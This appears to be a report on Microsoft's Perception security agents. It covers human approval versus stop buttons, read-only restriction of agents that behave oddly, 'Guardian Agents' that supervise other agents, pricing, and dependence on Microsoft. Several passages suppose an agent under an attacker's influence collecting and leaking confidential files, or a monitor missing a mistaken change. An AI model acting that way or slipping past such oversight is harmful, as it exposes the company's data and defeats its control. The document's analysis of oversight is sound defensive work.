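A user can stop a session while an agent is working, but this helps less the faster the agent works. An agent that changed one access right every five seconds would make 36 changes in the three minutes it might take somebody to notice a problem and react. The new triggers make it less likely that anyone is watching, although the agents they start only investigate and recommend. For agents that make changes, requiring approval beforehand is safer than relying on a stop button.

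UNU also raised the separation of duties, which many organisations already apply to their staff. Banks, for example, commonly have one employee prepare a large payment and another release it. Similarly, the person who sets a Perception agent's permissions should not be the only one who approves its actions. Microsoft's roles seem to allow this, but a small company may have only one person to do both jobs.

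On 19 October Microsoft announced controls that can restrict an AI agent without shutting it down. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, reported that new features in Perception and in Microsoft 365 E7, one of the company's subscription bundles, would assess the risk of each AI agent in a business. They could then block the agent from making changes, require a person to step in, or shut it down. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) explained that, partway through a task, an agent could lose permission to change data but still be able to read it.

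This partial restriction is useful when a security agent starts to behave oddly while investigating a live attack. Shutting the agent down would leave the attack unexamined, but in read-only mode it can finish the investigation while a person takes over the decisions. Read-only access still carries a risk, because an agent under an attacker's influence could collect confidential files, and a ban on changes would not necessarily prevent it from passing them on.

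Microsoft also planned "Guardian Agents" to supervise other agents' activity, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Extends Security Oversight to Workplace AI Agents* (2026). These could react faster than a person, but a Guardian Agent without information about the backup script would not flag the mistaken repair.

The October controls are mainly for the agents that a company's staff use, such as coding assistants. ThreatRoundup reports that at Ignite, Microsoft added a way to find 60 types of agent running on employees' Windows computers, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and to restrict any that their employer had not approved. Perception is therefore used to supervise AI as well as to defend with it. It is unclear whether Perception's own agents are supervised in the same way.

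### What Perception costs

The published cost information is mostly useful to existing customers. During the preview, Microsoft charged by the Security Compute Unit, and more demanding tasks used more units. Customers could not tell in advance how many units an investigation would take, which is presumably one reason Aragon Research's *Microsoft Copilot Cyber updates will be costly* urged caution about the units.

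WWT suggested that many large companies had in effect already paid part of the bill through their Microsoft subscriptions. E5 and E7 customers received 400 units a month for every 1,000 licences, up to 10,000 units, reached at 25,000 licences. But that allowance was for Security Copilot. Microsoft now prices Perception separately, so the free units may not cover it.

By late November, customers could pay for what they used or make a one- or three-year spending commitment, which Microsoft calls an AI Flex Plan. They can spend the committed money on several of the company's AI services, including GitHub Copilot. A dashboard breaks down spending by agent, playbook and user. Customers can set a budget, and an estimator that only administrators can open forecasts the bill. The product page gives no price per unit.

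These tools partly answer UNU's question about whether monthly costs are predictable. UNU's larger question was whether Perception saves money in a big organisation, and a customer needs its own figures to answer that. In the earlier example, analysts no longer had to read about 746 alerts a day. At an invented five minutes each, that saves 62 hours of work, or about $3,730 at $60 an hour. The agent handled 800 alerts, so it would save money at any price below about $4.66 an alert. If the analysts had only read half of those 746 alerts before, the break-even price would fall to about $2.33, although the company would also gain better coverage.

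Microsoft's July claim of a 50% saving is irrelevant to this calculation. TechRepublic pointed out that the claim applied to MDASH, not to the price of Perception or a customer's total security spending.

Charging by use also means that the bill rises during a large attack, because more alerts create more work for the agents when the customer needs them most. A customer who sets a budget should find out what happens when it runs out, because agents that stopped in the middle of an attack would be worse than an unexpectedly large bill.

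### Dependence on Microsoft

UNU called Perception's close connection to Microsoft's other products both one of its greatest strengths and a possible source of dependence. Montenegro argued that Microsoft's established position in large companies set Perception apart more than the agents did.

The dependence comes partly from which data the agents can use. Microsoft reduced this problem in November by letting the triage, investigation and detection agents use data from certain other security companies, with more to follow. The connections were still in preview, and customers have to check whether their own suppliers are included. By then Defender, the product in which Perception runs, could take in data through more than 500 connectors and keep it for 90 days at no extra charge, according to ThreatRoundup.

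Perception may be able to read data from another supplier's security product without being able to act through it. If the invoice company protects its laptops with a rival's software, the Attack Investigation Agent might correctly determine from an alert that a laptop needs isolating, but a person might still have to open the rival's program and isolate it. A company with products from many suppliers could therefore get most of the analysis but much less of the automatic response. TechRepublic advised such companies to confirm which data and actions Perception supports outside Microsoft's products.

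More connections can also make it harder to leave Microsoft. A company that sends all its security data there will build up playbooks, detection rules and session records. If it moves to Google or another supplier, it may have to rewrite the rules and could lose the history of why its staff approved or rejected past changes. UNU recommended checking during the preview that these records could be exported. A three-year payment plan shared among several Microsoft services would give the company another reason to stay.

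At Ignite, Microsoft announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations, including Mastercard, Volvo Cars and KPMG, to write open standards for checking what AI systems do. Common standards could make it easier for buyers to compare suppliers. ThreatRoundup called the initiative "a promise for now, not a product".
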